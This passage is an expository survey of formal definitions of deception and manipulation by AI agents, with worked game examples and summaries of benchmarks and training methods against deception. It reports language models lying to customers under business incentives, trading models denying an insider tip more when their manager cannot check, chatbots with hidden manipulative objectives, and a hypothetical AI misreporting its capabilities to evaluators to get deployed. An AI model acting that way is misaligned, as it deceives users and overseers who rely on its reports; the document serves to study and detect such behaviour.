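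A model may also not believe the guarantee. If it suspects that no ambulance is coming, it should keep telling the user to call one, and the test would wrongly find that the model did not intend the user to get help. If it suspects that it is being tested, it may give the reply it thinks the tester wants, with or without the guarantee. Asking the model what it believes would help only if it answered honestly, and whether it did depends partly on what it intended by its answer.

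## What it means to deceive

A model that misreports its beliefs so that a tester will draw the wrong conclusion is deceiving the tester. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt adapted this idea to structural causal games in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restated their definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) and trained agents with it. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule also restated it, in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), and used it to decide which research on deceptive algorithms needs safeguards.

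An agent S (the signaller) deceives an agent T (the target) about a proposition $\varphi$ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T believes $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is false;
3. S does not believe $\varphi$.

The first condition uses the counterfactual test of intention. The other two need a definition of belief.

### Belief as acceptance

A causal game has no variable for what an agent thinks, so the 2023 definition infers belief from behaviour. T believes $\varphi$ if it acts as though it had observed that $\varphi$ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that $\varphi$ is false. Let $d$ be T's actual decision, and let $d_{\varphi}$ and $d_{\neg\varphi}$ be the decisions it would have made after observing that $\varphi$ is true or false. Then T believes $\varphi$ if

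$$d = d_{\varphi} \quad\text{and}\quad d_{\varphi} \neq d_{\neg\varphi}.$$

For example, a driver counts as believing that a bridge is safe if she crosses it, would also have crossed if an inspection had found it sound, and would have turned back if the inspection had found a crack. Starace and colleagues call this attitude *acceptance*, which means acting as though one were certain.

The definition sensibly rules out both contradictory beliefs and false beliefs about things T observes directly. T can't believe both $\varphi$ and its negation, because $d$ would have to equal two different decisions. If T has observed that $\varphi$ is false, its decision is $d_{\neg\varphi}$. When this differs from $d_{\varphi}$, T doesn't believe $\varphi$. When the two decisions are the same, T's behaviour doesn't reveal whether it believes $\varphi$, so the definition assigns it no belief.

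### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game in which S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows its type and chooses whether to defend or retreat. T sees this choice but not the type, and then decides whether to attack. T earns 1 if it attacks a weak S or leaves a strong S alone, and 0 otherwise. S earns 2 if T doesn't attack, and it also earns 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

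In the equilibrium considered here, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. T learns nothing about S's strength from seeing it defend, so holding back gives T 0.9 on average and attacking gives it 0.1. An honest S would instead defend when strong and retreat when weak.

| S's policy | Utility if strong | Utility if weak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 |
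| Honest | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 |
| Honest, with no attack guaranteed when S is weak | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0 |

If a weak S were safe from attack whatever it did, the honest policy would be worth 3.0, more than the 2.9 from always defending. S therefore intentionally causes T not to attack when S is weak. When S is strong, T doesn't attack under either policy, so guaranteeing S's safety would change nothing. T believes that S is strong, because T acts as it would if it had observed a strong S, and would have attacked if it had observed a weak one. When S is weak, this belief is false and S doesn't believe that it is strong, so S deceives T. Sahbane and colleagues write that S does not believe it is "weak", but this must be a misprint for "strong", since the third condition concerns the same proposition as the second.

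The third condition holds because it only requires S to lack the belief that $\varphi$ is true. S defends whatever it observes, so its behaviour doesn't depend on its type, and in the formal sense it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. The condition follows the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deception rather than the traditional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a case in which Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when it is actually dangerous. Michael deceives her on Carson's definition but not on the traditional one.

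Combining Carson's condition with belief as acceptance gives a harsher result. Suppose a car dealer sincerely thinks a car is safe, but would praise it in the same words if he learned that it wasn't. His sales talk doesn't depend on the car's safety, so if we consider only that decision, he doesn't count as believing the car is safe. If the car is dangerous and he makes the sale, he has deceived his customer. We could defend him by including other decisions, such as lending the car to his daughter, which he might do only because he thinks it's safe. But then he acts on the belief in one decision and ignores it in another, and someone has to choose which decision counts.

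The war game has a second equilibrium, which Sahbane and colleagues don't discuss. S always retreats, and T attacks only if S defends. S then earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. T again doesn't attack a weak S because it falsely believes S is strong, but S doesn't deceive T. A weak S prefers to retreat anyway, and even if T were guaranteed not to attack a weak S, S's best alternative policy would earn only 2.0. This equilibrium is far-fetched, since T has to treat defending as a sign of weakness. But it shows that T can have the same false belief, and S can benefit from it, without S deceiving T.

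### Lies, concealment and honest mistakes

S deceives T in the war game without making a statement, so deception doesn't require lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kant's example of someone who, to catch a thief, packs a bag as though leaving on holiday. True statements can also deceive, as when an academic books a hotel room as "Dr." hoping the staff will take him for a physician.

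Lying doesn't require deception either. A lie may fail to convince anyone, and some lies aren't meant to. Carson imagines a student who tells the dean that he didn't cheat, knowing that the dean knows he did. The dean punishes only those who confess, so the student goes unpunished. Under the 2023 definition, this correctly doesn't qualify as deception. The student intentionally causes the dean's decision not to punish him, and the dean would make the same decision if he observed that the student was innocent. But the dean would also make it if he observed that the student was guilty, so by this definition the dean has no false belief.

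Philosophers disagree about whether concealing information deceives someone or only keeps them uninformed, as when a person hides part of a newspaper so that another won't learn about an earthquake. On the 2023 definition, the answer depends on what the uninformed person does. Suppose S can hide behind a screen in the war game, so that T can't see whether it retreats. T still holds back because S is probably strong, so a weak S can retreat safely and earn 3, rather than the 1 it would get for retreating in the open. T acts as if it had observed a strong S, so the weak S has deceived it by hiding. If T attacked by default, hiding the same fact would leave it with a true belief.

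The third condition excludes most honest mistakes. In another example from the encyclopedia, Steffi wrongly thinks there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul, who believes her. If she acts on the belief herself, perhaps by making other plans, she doesn't deceive him. For the same reason, Starace and colleagues exclude hallucinations by language models when the system operates as though its output were true.

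Misunderstandings are harder to exclude. Steffi believes that there is a talk on David Lewis and the Christians, and tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". Paul takes this to mean C. S. Lewis. Suppose Steffi wants Paul to come, and he does, but he would have stayed at home had he thought the talk was about David Lewis. All three conditions hold, even though Steffi told Paul the truth as she saw it. She intentionally caused his decision, he falsely believes that the talk is about C. S. Lewis, and she doesn't believe this.

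### An order to leave the room

An invented case illustrates the problem. S wants quiet and orders T out of the room. T assumes that there is a fire and leaves. S gains 10 from quiet and loses 1 by giving the order, so the order yields 9 and saying nothing yields 0. If T were going to leave anyway, saying nothing would yield 10, so S intentionally causes T to leave. T would also have left if he had observed a fire, and would have stayed if he had observed that there was none, since he doesn't take orders from S. He therefore believes that there is a fire. S doesn't believe this and stays in the room.

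Under the conditions as Sahbane and colleagues and Starace and colleagues restate them, S has deceived T about a fire that S never thought of. Carson's definition avoids this result because it requires the deceiver to intentionally cause the belief, whereas the first condition of the 2023 definition requires only that S intentionally cause T's decision. This may be because the decision is a variable in the game, while the belief is only a description of how T behaves.

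We could repair the definition by adding a variable for T's belief between the order and T's departure. If S knows how T will take the order, the belief is a means to the quiet, and S intends it just as the coffee robot intends to get the beans. If the misunderstanding never occurred to S, S's model has no such variable, and S doesn't intend the belief. But this repair brings back the mental states that the behavioural definition was meant to avoid.

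One repair that keeps to behaviour adds a fourth condition, that S would have acted differently if T had been able to observe whether $\varphi$ was true. In the war game, a T that could see S's type would attack a weak S whether S defended or retreated. A weak S would then get 0 for defending and 1 for retreating, so it would retreat. A weak S therefore defends only because T can't see its type. In the quiet-room case, an S who expects T simply to obey would give the order even if T could see that nothing was burning, whereas an S who was counting on the misunderstanding would not.

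### Idle beliefs and partial beliefs

The original definition can also miss cases. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone that Napoleon was tiny. If none of her decisions depends on Napoleon's height, she has no belief about it in the formal sense, so under this definition the chatbot can't have deceived her. Neither the traditional definition nor *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), which models agents that reason about one another to different depths, has this restriction. In the 2024 framework, a deceptive policy is one that "knowingly installs false belief", and a change in the victim's behaviour is a further effect that makes the deception useful. We can bring the Napoleon belief within the 2023 definition by adding a decision that depends on it, such as how to answer a quiz question, but the chatbot would then have to cause that answer intentionally.

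The definition has more trouble with degrees of confidence. Suppose an investor would put $10,000 into a fund if she knew it was sound and nothing if she knew it was a fraud. A fraudster raises her confidence that the fund is sound from 10% to 60%, and she invests $5,000. She would have invested a different amount if she had observed that the fund was sound or that it was a fraud, so under the definition she believes neither, and the fraudster hasn't deceived her.

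The definition can also attribute beliefs that people don't have. In the war game, suppose that attacking a weak S is worth 10 to T instead of 1. After seeing S defend, T now expects 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 from attacking and 0.9 from holding back, so it attacks. It would also attack if it had observed that S was weak, and would hold back if it had observed that S was strong. By the definition, T therefore believes that S is weak, even though it assigns this a probability of only 10%.

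The same thing happens whenever someone takes a precaution. A homeowner buys fire insurance. She would also buy it if she knew that her house was going to burn down this year, but not if she knew that it wasn't, so she counts as believing that it will. The insurer, who told her the exact risk, intentionally caused her to buy the policy and doesn't believe that the house will burn down. If it doesn't, the honest insurer has met all three conditions for deceiving her. The fourth condition doesn't rule this case out, because the insurer wouldn't try to sell a policy to someone who knew that her house was safe. To classify the investor and the homeowner correctly, we would have to compare their confidence before and after the other party influenced them, and check whether it moved away from the truth.

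### Training agents not to deceive

In small games without these complications, the definition is precise enough for a computer to apply. Sahbane and colleagues used it to compare two ways of training an agent not to deceive.

The first uses *path-specific objectives*, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, introduced for what they call delicate parts of an environment. These are parts for which it is hard to specify a good reward and which a motivated agent could easily exploit, such as a user's political beliefs. Their method gives the agent no credit for its effects on the delicate variables $\mathbf{Z}$. Instead of its actual utility after an action $a$, the agent maximises

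$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a},$$

the utility it would get from taking $a$ and then following its policy $\pi$, if the variables in $\mathbf{Z}$ took the values they would have had under a default action $\bar a$. If a recommender shifts someone's politics, it is therefore scored as though their politics had developed as they would have under the default recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the result as an agent that doesn't intend to use the delicate variables, in the sense of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. The agent may still change them as a side effect. They consider this safe only if the variables are *stable*, which means that they are unlikely to come to harm unless an agent has an incentive to influence them.

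In the war game, the delicate variable is T's decision. Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from S's action to T's decision during training, so that S couldn't affect whether T attacked. S could then influence only the 1 point for its preferred action. The honest policy earns this point every time, while always defending earns it 90% of the time, so S learned to be honest.

This worked because a weak S prefers to retreat. If both types preferred to defend, S would defend with or without the arrow, and T would be just as mistaken about a weak S. But S wouldn't be deceiving T by the definition, because it would defend even if it were safe from attack. T's false belief would be the kind of side effect that Farquhar and colleagues warn about.

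In the second game, S can gain only by influencing T. A number $X$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and T has to bet on it. S knows $X$ and sends T a number. S normally gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten, when a variable $Y$ equals 1, it gains more if T bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). Suppose a correct bet is worth 1 to S, and a bet on the next number up is worth 2 when $Y = 1$. S then earns 1 by always reporting $X$, and an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 by reporting the next number when $Y = 1$. T does best to follow S's reports in either case, because it wins 90% of its bets even when S is deceptive and would win only a third by guessing.

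If we remove the arrow from S's message to T's bet, nothing that S sends affects what it earns, so it has no reason to prefer a true report to a false one or to a random number. T also can't learn anything about $X$ from S, because removing the arrow blocks honest reports as well as deceptive ones. Sahbane and colleagues note that, for the same reason, an agent trained this way won't try to persuade, teach or coordinate with a human.

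Their alternative, *shielding*, leaves the arrow in place and checks policies for deception. Training starts from a reference policy known to be safe. When the agent finds a better policy, the check computes, for every setting of the game, whether S intends to cause T's decision, whether each agent believes $\varphi$ and whether $\varphi$ is true. If the three conditions for deception all hold in any one setting, the check rejects the policy. Otherwise the policy becomes the new reference.

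| Method | War game: deceptive? | War game: performance | Number game: deceptive? | Number game: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | yes | optimal | yes | optimal |
| Path-specific objective | no | best honest policy | no | worse than the best honest policy |
| Shielding | no | best honest policy | no | best honest policy |

Shielding therefore did better in one of the two games and equally well in the other. Both games are tiny, with two settings to check in the war game and six in the number game. Sahbane and colleagues also kept T's policy fixed, although a real target might stop trusting an agent that deceived it more often. They acknowledge that checking every setting may become infeasible in larger problems and that shielding needs a safe policy to start from. The check also shares every fault of the definition, so it would reject the order to leave the room and the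 honest sale of fire insurance, and accept the policy of the fraudster who only half convinced his investor.

### Measuring deception in dialogue

Nobody can list every setting for conversations between language models, so most recent measures drop the first condition and assess only effects on the listener or the words themselves.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure how far a conversation moves the listener from the truth. Let $x$ be a list of facts, each coded 1 if true and 0 if false, and let $b_0$ and $b_n$ be the listener's degrees of belief in them before and after $n$ statements by the speaker. The *belief misalignment* is

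$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert x - b_n\rVert_1 - \lVert x - b_0\rVert_1\Big),$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a house has no garage, and four statements by the seller raise the buyer's confidence that it has one from 0.5 to 0.9. The score is then (0.9 − 0.5)/4 = 0.1. The measure handles the half-convinced investor correctly, and an insurer who brings a homeowner's estimate of the risk closer to the truth scores below zero. However, a seller who sincerely thinks that there is a garage scores the same as one who is lying.

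Twenty people rated 60 model-generated dialogues for deceptiveness, and their ratings correlated more strongly with belief misalignment (0.79) than with any of four other measures. The correlation was 0.74 for the size of the change in the listener's beliefs in either direction, and 0.61 for the share of statements that were false. Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a penalty in training. In the house-selling task, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this penalty had a misalignment of 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. It also scored lower on selling (0.40 compared with 0.53), though scores varied widely between conversations.

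*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) scores a reply against the background information, without considering intention or the listener. It breaks that information into single facts, weights each from 1 to 3 by importance, and scores how far the reply omits, distorts, evades or obscures it. The index is a weighted average of these scores. For example, if a reply entirely omits a decisive fact (weight 3) and faithfully reports a peripheral one (weight 1), the decisive fact scores 1 on omission and 0 on the other three scales, an average of 0.25, and the index is (3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0) / 4 ≈ 0.19. This method shows an auditor exactly what the reply left out. But the score stays the same if the listener sees through the reply, whereas under the 2023 definition deception requires T to end up with a false belief.

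Other researchers drop intention from the definition but keep the false belief. *AI Deception* (2025) requires a signal to systematically induce false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count as deception any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, and distinguish two kinds by their origin. The deception is *behavioural* if it is a side effect of training, as with an invented citation. It is *strategic* if the system has an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. Under the last requirement, the order to leave the room would not be strategic deception. Shi and colleagues also surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omission.

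In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that a definition of deceit must include intention. A system could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit doing so. A quarter of the time it would trade and not admit it, which would count as deceit under a measure based only on outputs, even though the system didn't choose the false report for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov's definition requires a system to misrepresent what it knows with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective.

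| Source | Is intention required? | Must the listener end up with a false belief? | Must the speaker know or believe otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 definition | yes, to cause the decision | yes, and a decision must depend on it | the speaker must not believe it |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | no | yes, by degrees | no |
| Cai and colleagues | no | no | no |
| *AI Deception* | no | yes, and it must change actions in the speaker's favour | no |
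| Shi and colleagues | only for strategic deception | yes | no |
| Shkolnikov | yes, to mislead | no | yes |

Some benchmarks cover part of what these measures miss by checking what the model knows or changing its incentives. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does both. Models play customer-service agents in 112 cases, and in 64 of them the company owes the customer something, such as a refund. Before each conversation, a neutral question tests whether the model can work out what the customer is owed, and only the cases it gets right count towards its deception score. This check is close to the third condition, although knowing the answer to a neutral question isn't quite the same as acting on it in a negotiation.

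When the 18 models had only a private business incentive to deny the claim, they lied in about 24% of the scored conversations on average. When instructed to deny it and give a false explanation, they lied in about 69%. With the incentive alone, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than half the time. Among the 11 models that lied most readily without instructions, lies succeeded about 18% of the time with a distrustful simulated customer and 58% with a trusting one. So most of the lies to distrustful customers wouldn't count as deception by the 2023 definition, because the customer noticed them. The experimenters could also have tested for intention by guaranteeing that the company would keep the money whatever the agent said, and checking whether the agent still lied.

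*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) varies the pressure on agents that use software tools. It pairs each of 477 tasks that put the agent under some pressure, such as a quota, with a version without that pressure, and compares the agent's report with what it did. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 professional scenarios and distinguishes four outside conditions that may induce deception: pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict. If an agent misreports only under pressure, the pressure is probably part of the cause. But removing a quota isn't the same as guaranteeing that the agent will meet it, and neither comparison shows whether the agent needed anyone to believe the report.

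Shkolnikov tested this last point with a version of the fourth condition. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system that had acted on a confidential tip. Their manager, Amy, asked whether they had received non-public information. In one version Amy already knew about the tip, and in the other she had only the system's report to go on. When Amy didn't know, Gemma's preference for denying it was 33 percentage points stronger, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. So the models' choice of answer depended partly on whether it could mislead her. The effect varied greatly depending on whether the question was phrased positively or negatively, from 59 points to 8 for Gemma and from 25 to 1 for Qwen.

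The models' goal in misleading Amy is less clear. When Shkolnikov told them that their objective was to maximise returns, they became more inclined to deny the tip if the denial protected their profits, by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. If they were pursuing that objective, they should have become less inclined to deny the tip when doing so would cost them profits, but they still became more inclined, by 3 and 4 points. This comparison was exploratory, and the models didn't reliably recognise which answer would cost them money, so they may have misjudged the stakes or may not have been pursuing returns.

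## Manipulation that works without false beliefs

A trading system that denies having received a tip benefits only if its manager believes the denial. Other ways of influencing people don't require a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that Irving might use to change Tonya's plans. One is to draw her attention to something she fears about the plan and heighten the fear. Suppose she plans to fly to see a friend, and Irving sends her true reports of plane crashes until she is too frightened to board. If asked how likely a crash was, she would still give the same correct figure as before.

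If we drop the false belief from the 2023 definition of deception, little remains except that S intentionally causes T's decision. That covers Irving, but also a friend who lays out the evidence and a shop that cuts its prices. A definition of manipulation therefore needs another condition in place of the false belief. Philosophers have suggested that manipulation is hidden, that it puts people into faulty states of mind, or that it bypasses their reason.

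Irving might count as a deceiver under the 2023 definition, but only because a precaution can count as a belief under it, as it did for the homeowner who bought fire insurance. Tonya stays home as if she knew her plane would crash, yet she is no more confident of a crash than before.

Suppose the trip is worth 100 to Tonya, a crash would lower her utility by 1,000,000, and she correctly puts the chance of a crash at 1 in 10 million. The risk lowers the expected value of flying by 0.1, so flying is worth 99.9 to her and staying at home 0. Her staying is worth 10 to Irving, and sending the reports lowers his utility by 1, so sending them is worth 9 to him and silence 0. If she were going to stay anyway, silence would be worth 10, more than the 9 from sending the reports. The same is true if she were going to be afraid anyway, because the fear would keep her at home. Irving therefore intends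 both the fear and the decision.

### Influence the target doesn't notice

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating people as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. An influence is covert if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Deception is a special case of manipulation. Someone who wants their partner to clean the house could falsely say that the partner's mother-in-law is about to visit, but they could also make the partner feel subtly guilty, which requires no false belief.

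One argument for this account is that it distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. We usually know when someone is trying to persuade or coerce us, but we often discover manipulation only afterwards, if at all, and then feel played.

In a causal game, the account would replace the false belief with the condition that T doesn't know how S's decision affects T's. Irving would then manipulate Tonya if she thinks he is just sharing the news, but not if she knows he is trying to scare her, even if his reports and her fear are the same in both cases. Similarly, the addictive recommender would manipulate users who have no idea why they keep watching, but not users who know why and watch anyway.

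This seems too narrow. Peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips are standard examples of manipulation, and they are hard for the target to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed. They argue that once we know about an influence, we can take it into account like any other. That is plausible for the surgeon who quotes a survival rate, since a patient who knows about the effect of wording can work out the fatality rate. It is less plausible for a craving or a fear of flying, which may persist after we learn where it came from.

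The condition is also too broad if we use only the part about hiddenness. Users of the helpful recommender may understand its workings no better than users of the addictive one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that many AI systems may already count as covert simply because people don't understand how they work. To separate the two recommenders, Susser and colleagues would have to rely on the other part of their definition, the exploitation of vulnerabilities. They use this part to judge which nudges, or small changes to how a choice is presented, are manipulative. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it helps people think. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works through a bias that customers don't notice, although the benefit may justify it. To apply this part of the definition, a causal game would need a variable for the vulnerability.

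### Faulty states and mistakes

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is focused on something barely relevant to the choice. On this account, a false belief is only one of the faulty states a manipulator can produce.

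The corresponding condition is that S intentionally causes a faulty state in T. Tonya's fear is out of proportion to a risk of 1 in 10 million, and she is thinking about the few planes that crashed rather than the many that landed. Irving therefore manipulates her whether or not she knows what he is doing. The recommender manipulates its users if a craving for something they don't value counts as a faulty desire.

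We still have to say whose norms count. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* describes Noggle as using the norms the influencer endorses, so he doesn't have to settle what rationality or autonomy requires. On this view, if Irving is terrified of flying and thinks Tonya should be too, he isn't manipulating her, just as someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith isn't lying. But in the recommender example, the system isn't given any view about which cravings people ought to have, so we need a standard from outside the system to call its influence manipulative. Some philosophers prefer an objective standard for people as well.

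The 1996 proposal also does not easily cover nagging and emotional blackmail, which can work without putting the target into a faulty state. Noggle therefore broadens it in *Manipulation* (2025) to the *Mistake Account*, on which manipulation introduces a mistake into the target's mental states *or processes*. According to this account, pressure works because the target acts *akratically*, against their own better judgement. If Tonya agrees to something just to stop Irving's nagging, while thinking that she shouldn't, her mistake lies in the choice.

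Causal games can represent this kind of mistake quite easily because T has its own utility. We could say that S manipulates T if S intentionally causes T to choose an option that is worse for T than another available option. In the earlier game with a user who chooses, watching addictive content was worth −1 to the user and switching off was worth 0. By this test, a user who watches is making a mistake, and so is Tonya when she gives up 99.9 for 0.

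But the result depends on how we treat the fear. Suppose it would make the flight miserable, lowering the value of flying for Tonya by another 150. Flying is then worth −50.1, and she does better to stay at home. If resisting the craving likewise reduces the value of switching off by 2, switching off is worth −2 and the user does better to keep watching, at −1. Neither person is now choosing badly. Any mistake lies in the fear or the craving, so we again have to judge whether a mental state is faulty. The claim that pressure works through akrasia is also questionable, since giving in may be the sensible response to someone who would otherwise sulk all weekend.

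### Getting around deliberation

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a hidden message makes people buy a drink without thinking. But the encyclopedia points out that none of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's deliberation so completely. She thinks about the flight and decides against it.

A weaker version says only that manipulation changes a decision by some route other than the person's reasons. We can express this in a causal game by holding those reasons fixed. Let $R$ be T's estimate of what each of its options would bring. S's policy $\pi$ bypasses $R$ in setting $e$, compared with a reference policy $\hat\pi$, if

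$$D^T_{\pi,\,R_{\hat\pi}}(e) \;\neq\; D^T_{\hat\pi}(e).$$

The left side is T's decision when S follows $\pi$ but $R$ keeps the value it would have had under $\hat\pi$. The right side is T's decision when S follows $\hat\pi$. If they differ, some of S's influence does not pass through T's estimates.

Irving's reports meet this condition because they change Tonya's decision without changing her estimate of the risk. The addictive policy meets it too. If the reference policy shows everyone comedy, a user who likes drama wouldn't expect to enjoy it and would switch off. Under the addictive policy, the same user watches even if we hold their expected enjoyment at that low level. The helpful policy does not meet the condition. It shows the user a drama, which they watch because they expect to enjoy it, and they would switch off if we held their expected enjoyment at the low level. The condition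 therefore separates the two recommenders, which hiddenness alone did not.

However, it also covers a graphic anti-smoking campaign that tells smokers nothing new. The campaign has the same causal structure as Irving's reports, since true pictures produce fear, and the fear changes the decision without changing the estimate of the risk. Yet such campaigns don't seem obviously manipulative. The relevant difference is that smoking is dangerous enough to warrant the fear. We could count a warranted fear as a reason, but then we have to decide which fears are warranted, as the faulty-state account also requires.

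Some recent accounts drop the idea of bypassing. Massimo Renzo, for example, argues that manipulators exploit people's capacity to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. The encyclopedia objects that such accounts need to specify which notion of a reason the manipulator interferes with, since there are many, such as moral, prudential or objective ones.

Combining the accounts doesn't remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues discuss Kenton and colleagues' definition for AI systems, which draws on bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and repercussions for the person. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is broad and might wrongly cover a story that plays on its readers' emotions.

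### Craving as a means

Both recommenders intend the user to watch, and they differ only in whether they intend the craving. We should add a second variable for the means that the helpful policy uses.

Let $K = 1$ if the user feels a craving, as before, and let $I = 1$ if the content matches the user's taste and so interests them. The user watches if either variable is 1. We again compare each recommender with "always comedy", which earns 0.5. The table shows how much "always comedy" would earn if, for drama fans, we held one variable at the value it takes under the recommender's own policy.

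| What we hold fixed for drama fans | Value taken from the addictive policy | Value taken from the helpful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whether they watch | 1 | 1 |
| Whether they feel a craving | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whether the content interests them | 0.5 | 1 |

Both recommenders earn 1, so an entry of 1 means the recommender intends the outcome. The helpful recommender therefore intends the interest, just as the addictive one intends the craving.

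Swapping the names of craving and interest would change none of the numbers, so the calculation can't show that one of them is a bad way to keep someone watching. The result also depends on how we model the user's state. If we used a single variable for the urge to keep watching, which is 1 if the user feels either craving or interest, both recommenders would intend the urge, and we could no longer tell them apart. We can therefore use the definition of intention to identify which means an agent relies on, but someone must first add the right variable to the model and judge whether that means is faulty.

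Researchers who study chatbots often judge the message instead of the user's state, which is easier but can mislead. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people talked to GPT-4o about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then applied four existing automated methods for rating manipulation or persuasion, but the ratings didn't track how far people's beliefs had moved. A message may contain flattery that has no effect on the reader. To show that an influence worked through a particular state, we would have to measure that state and check that the decision depended on it. The study measured beliefs, not cravings, so we can't infer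 from it how hard this would be for a recommender.

### What the target knows about the manipulator

Manipulation is often hidden, even if it needn't be. We might want a definition that lets us express this, but that is difficult in a causal game. In the definition of deception, T can have beliefs only about variables in the game, such as whether S is strong. S's intention isn't such a variable, because we work it out from outside the game. So we can't directly state that T doesn't know what S intends.

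One way around this is to add a chance variable for S's aim, which S observes and T does not. Suppose Irving is a harmless sharer of news with probability 0.9 and a schemer with probability 0.1. We can then ask what Tonya would do if she could see which he was. This fits the philosopher Alan Strudler's description of manipulation as working through a chain of events that has its effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". If Tonya would ignore the reports and fly on learning that Irving was a schemer, his success depends on her ignorance. He also relies on her ignorance, because if she could see his aim, he would lose 1 unit of utility by sending the reports and gain nothing, so he would stay silent.

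An experiment suggests that some influence by chatbots depends heavily on such ignorance. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. For some participants, the interface pointed out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Those participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than the beliefs of people who saw no disclosures. The disclosures also explained how the tactics might harm the user, so some of the effect may be due to general distrust of the model. The researchers had made the model subtle after an earlier trial with 12 people, in which its manipulation was often so obvious that participants recognised it without help. The result therefore applies to influence designed to go unnoticed, and about a fifth of that influence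 remained despite the disclosures.

The trial also showed that people can know some things about an influence and not others. One participant reported "the feeling that it was trying to push me" but did not know how it was doing so. Someone may be unaware of the influence itself, of how it works, or of what the other party wants.

A chance variable for S's aim works only if the players agree on the probabilities. A woman who has never suspected her friend of scheming doesn't assign a probability of 0.1 to his or her scheming. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, extend influence diagrams with several agents to cases like this. They define a *subjective model* as a game and, for each player, a probability distribution over subjective models. Since those models also contain beliefs, a player can have beliefs about another's beliefs,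 to any depth. The games players have in mind can differ in their variables, arrows and utilities.

In their example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly. The capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and the human can see which. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. It wrongly thinks that the human wants to screen out dangerous systems and can't see its capabilities, so it always reports that they are low and expects to be deployed. The human actually deploys it only if its report is true, so it averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, when it would have got 1 by reporting honestly.

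We can describe Irving and Tonya in the same way. In the true game, Irving gains if Tonya stays at home. In the game she thinks they are playing, he gains by keeping her informed, and perhaps no arrow leads from his reports to her fear. Irving knows both the true game and what she thinks. This model can represent her ignorance of both what he wants and how the reports affect her.

Foxabbott and colleagues don't define intention, but we could combine the two ideas. For each subjective model $\mathcal{G}$ that T considers possible, we work out what S would intentionally cause in it. T is then unaware that S intends to put T into state $m$ if T gives very little probability to the models in which S does so:

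$$P_T\big(\{\mathcal{G} : \text{S intentionally causes } M = m \text{ in } \mathcal{G}\}\big) < \varepsilon,$$

where $M$ is the variable for T's state and $\varepsilon$ is a small threshold. Some technical work remains, since we would have to say what the same guarantee means in games with different variables and settings.

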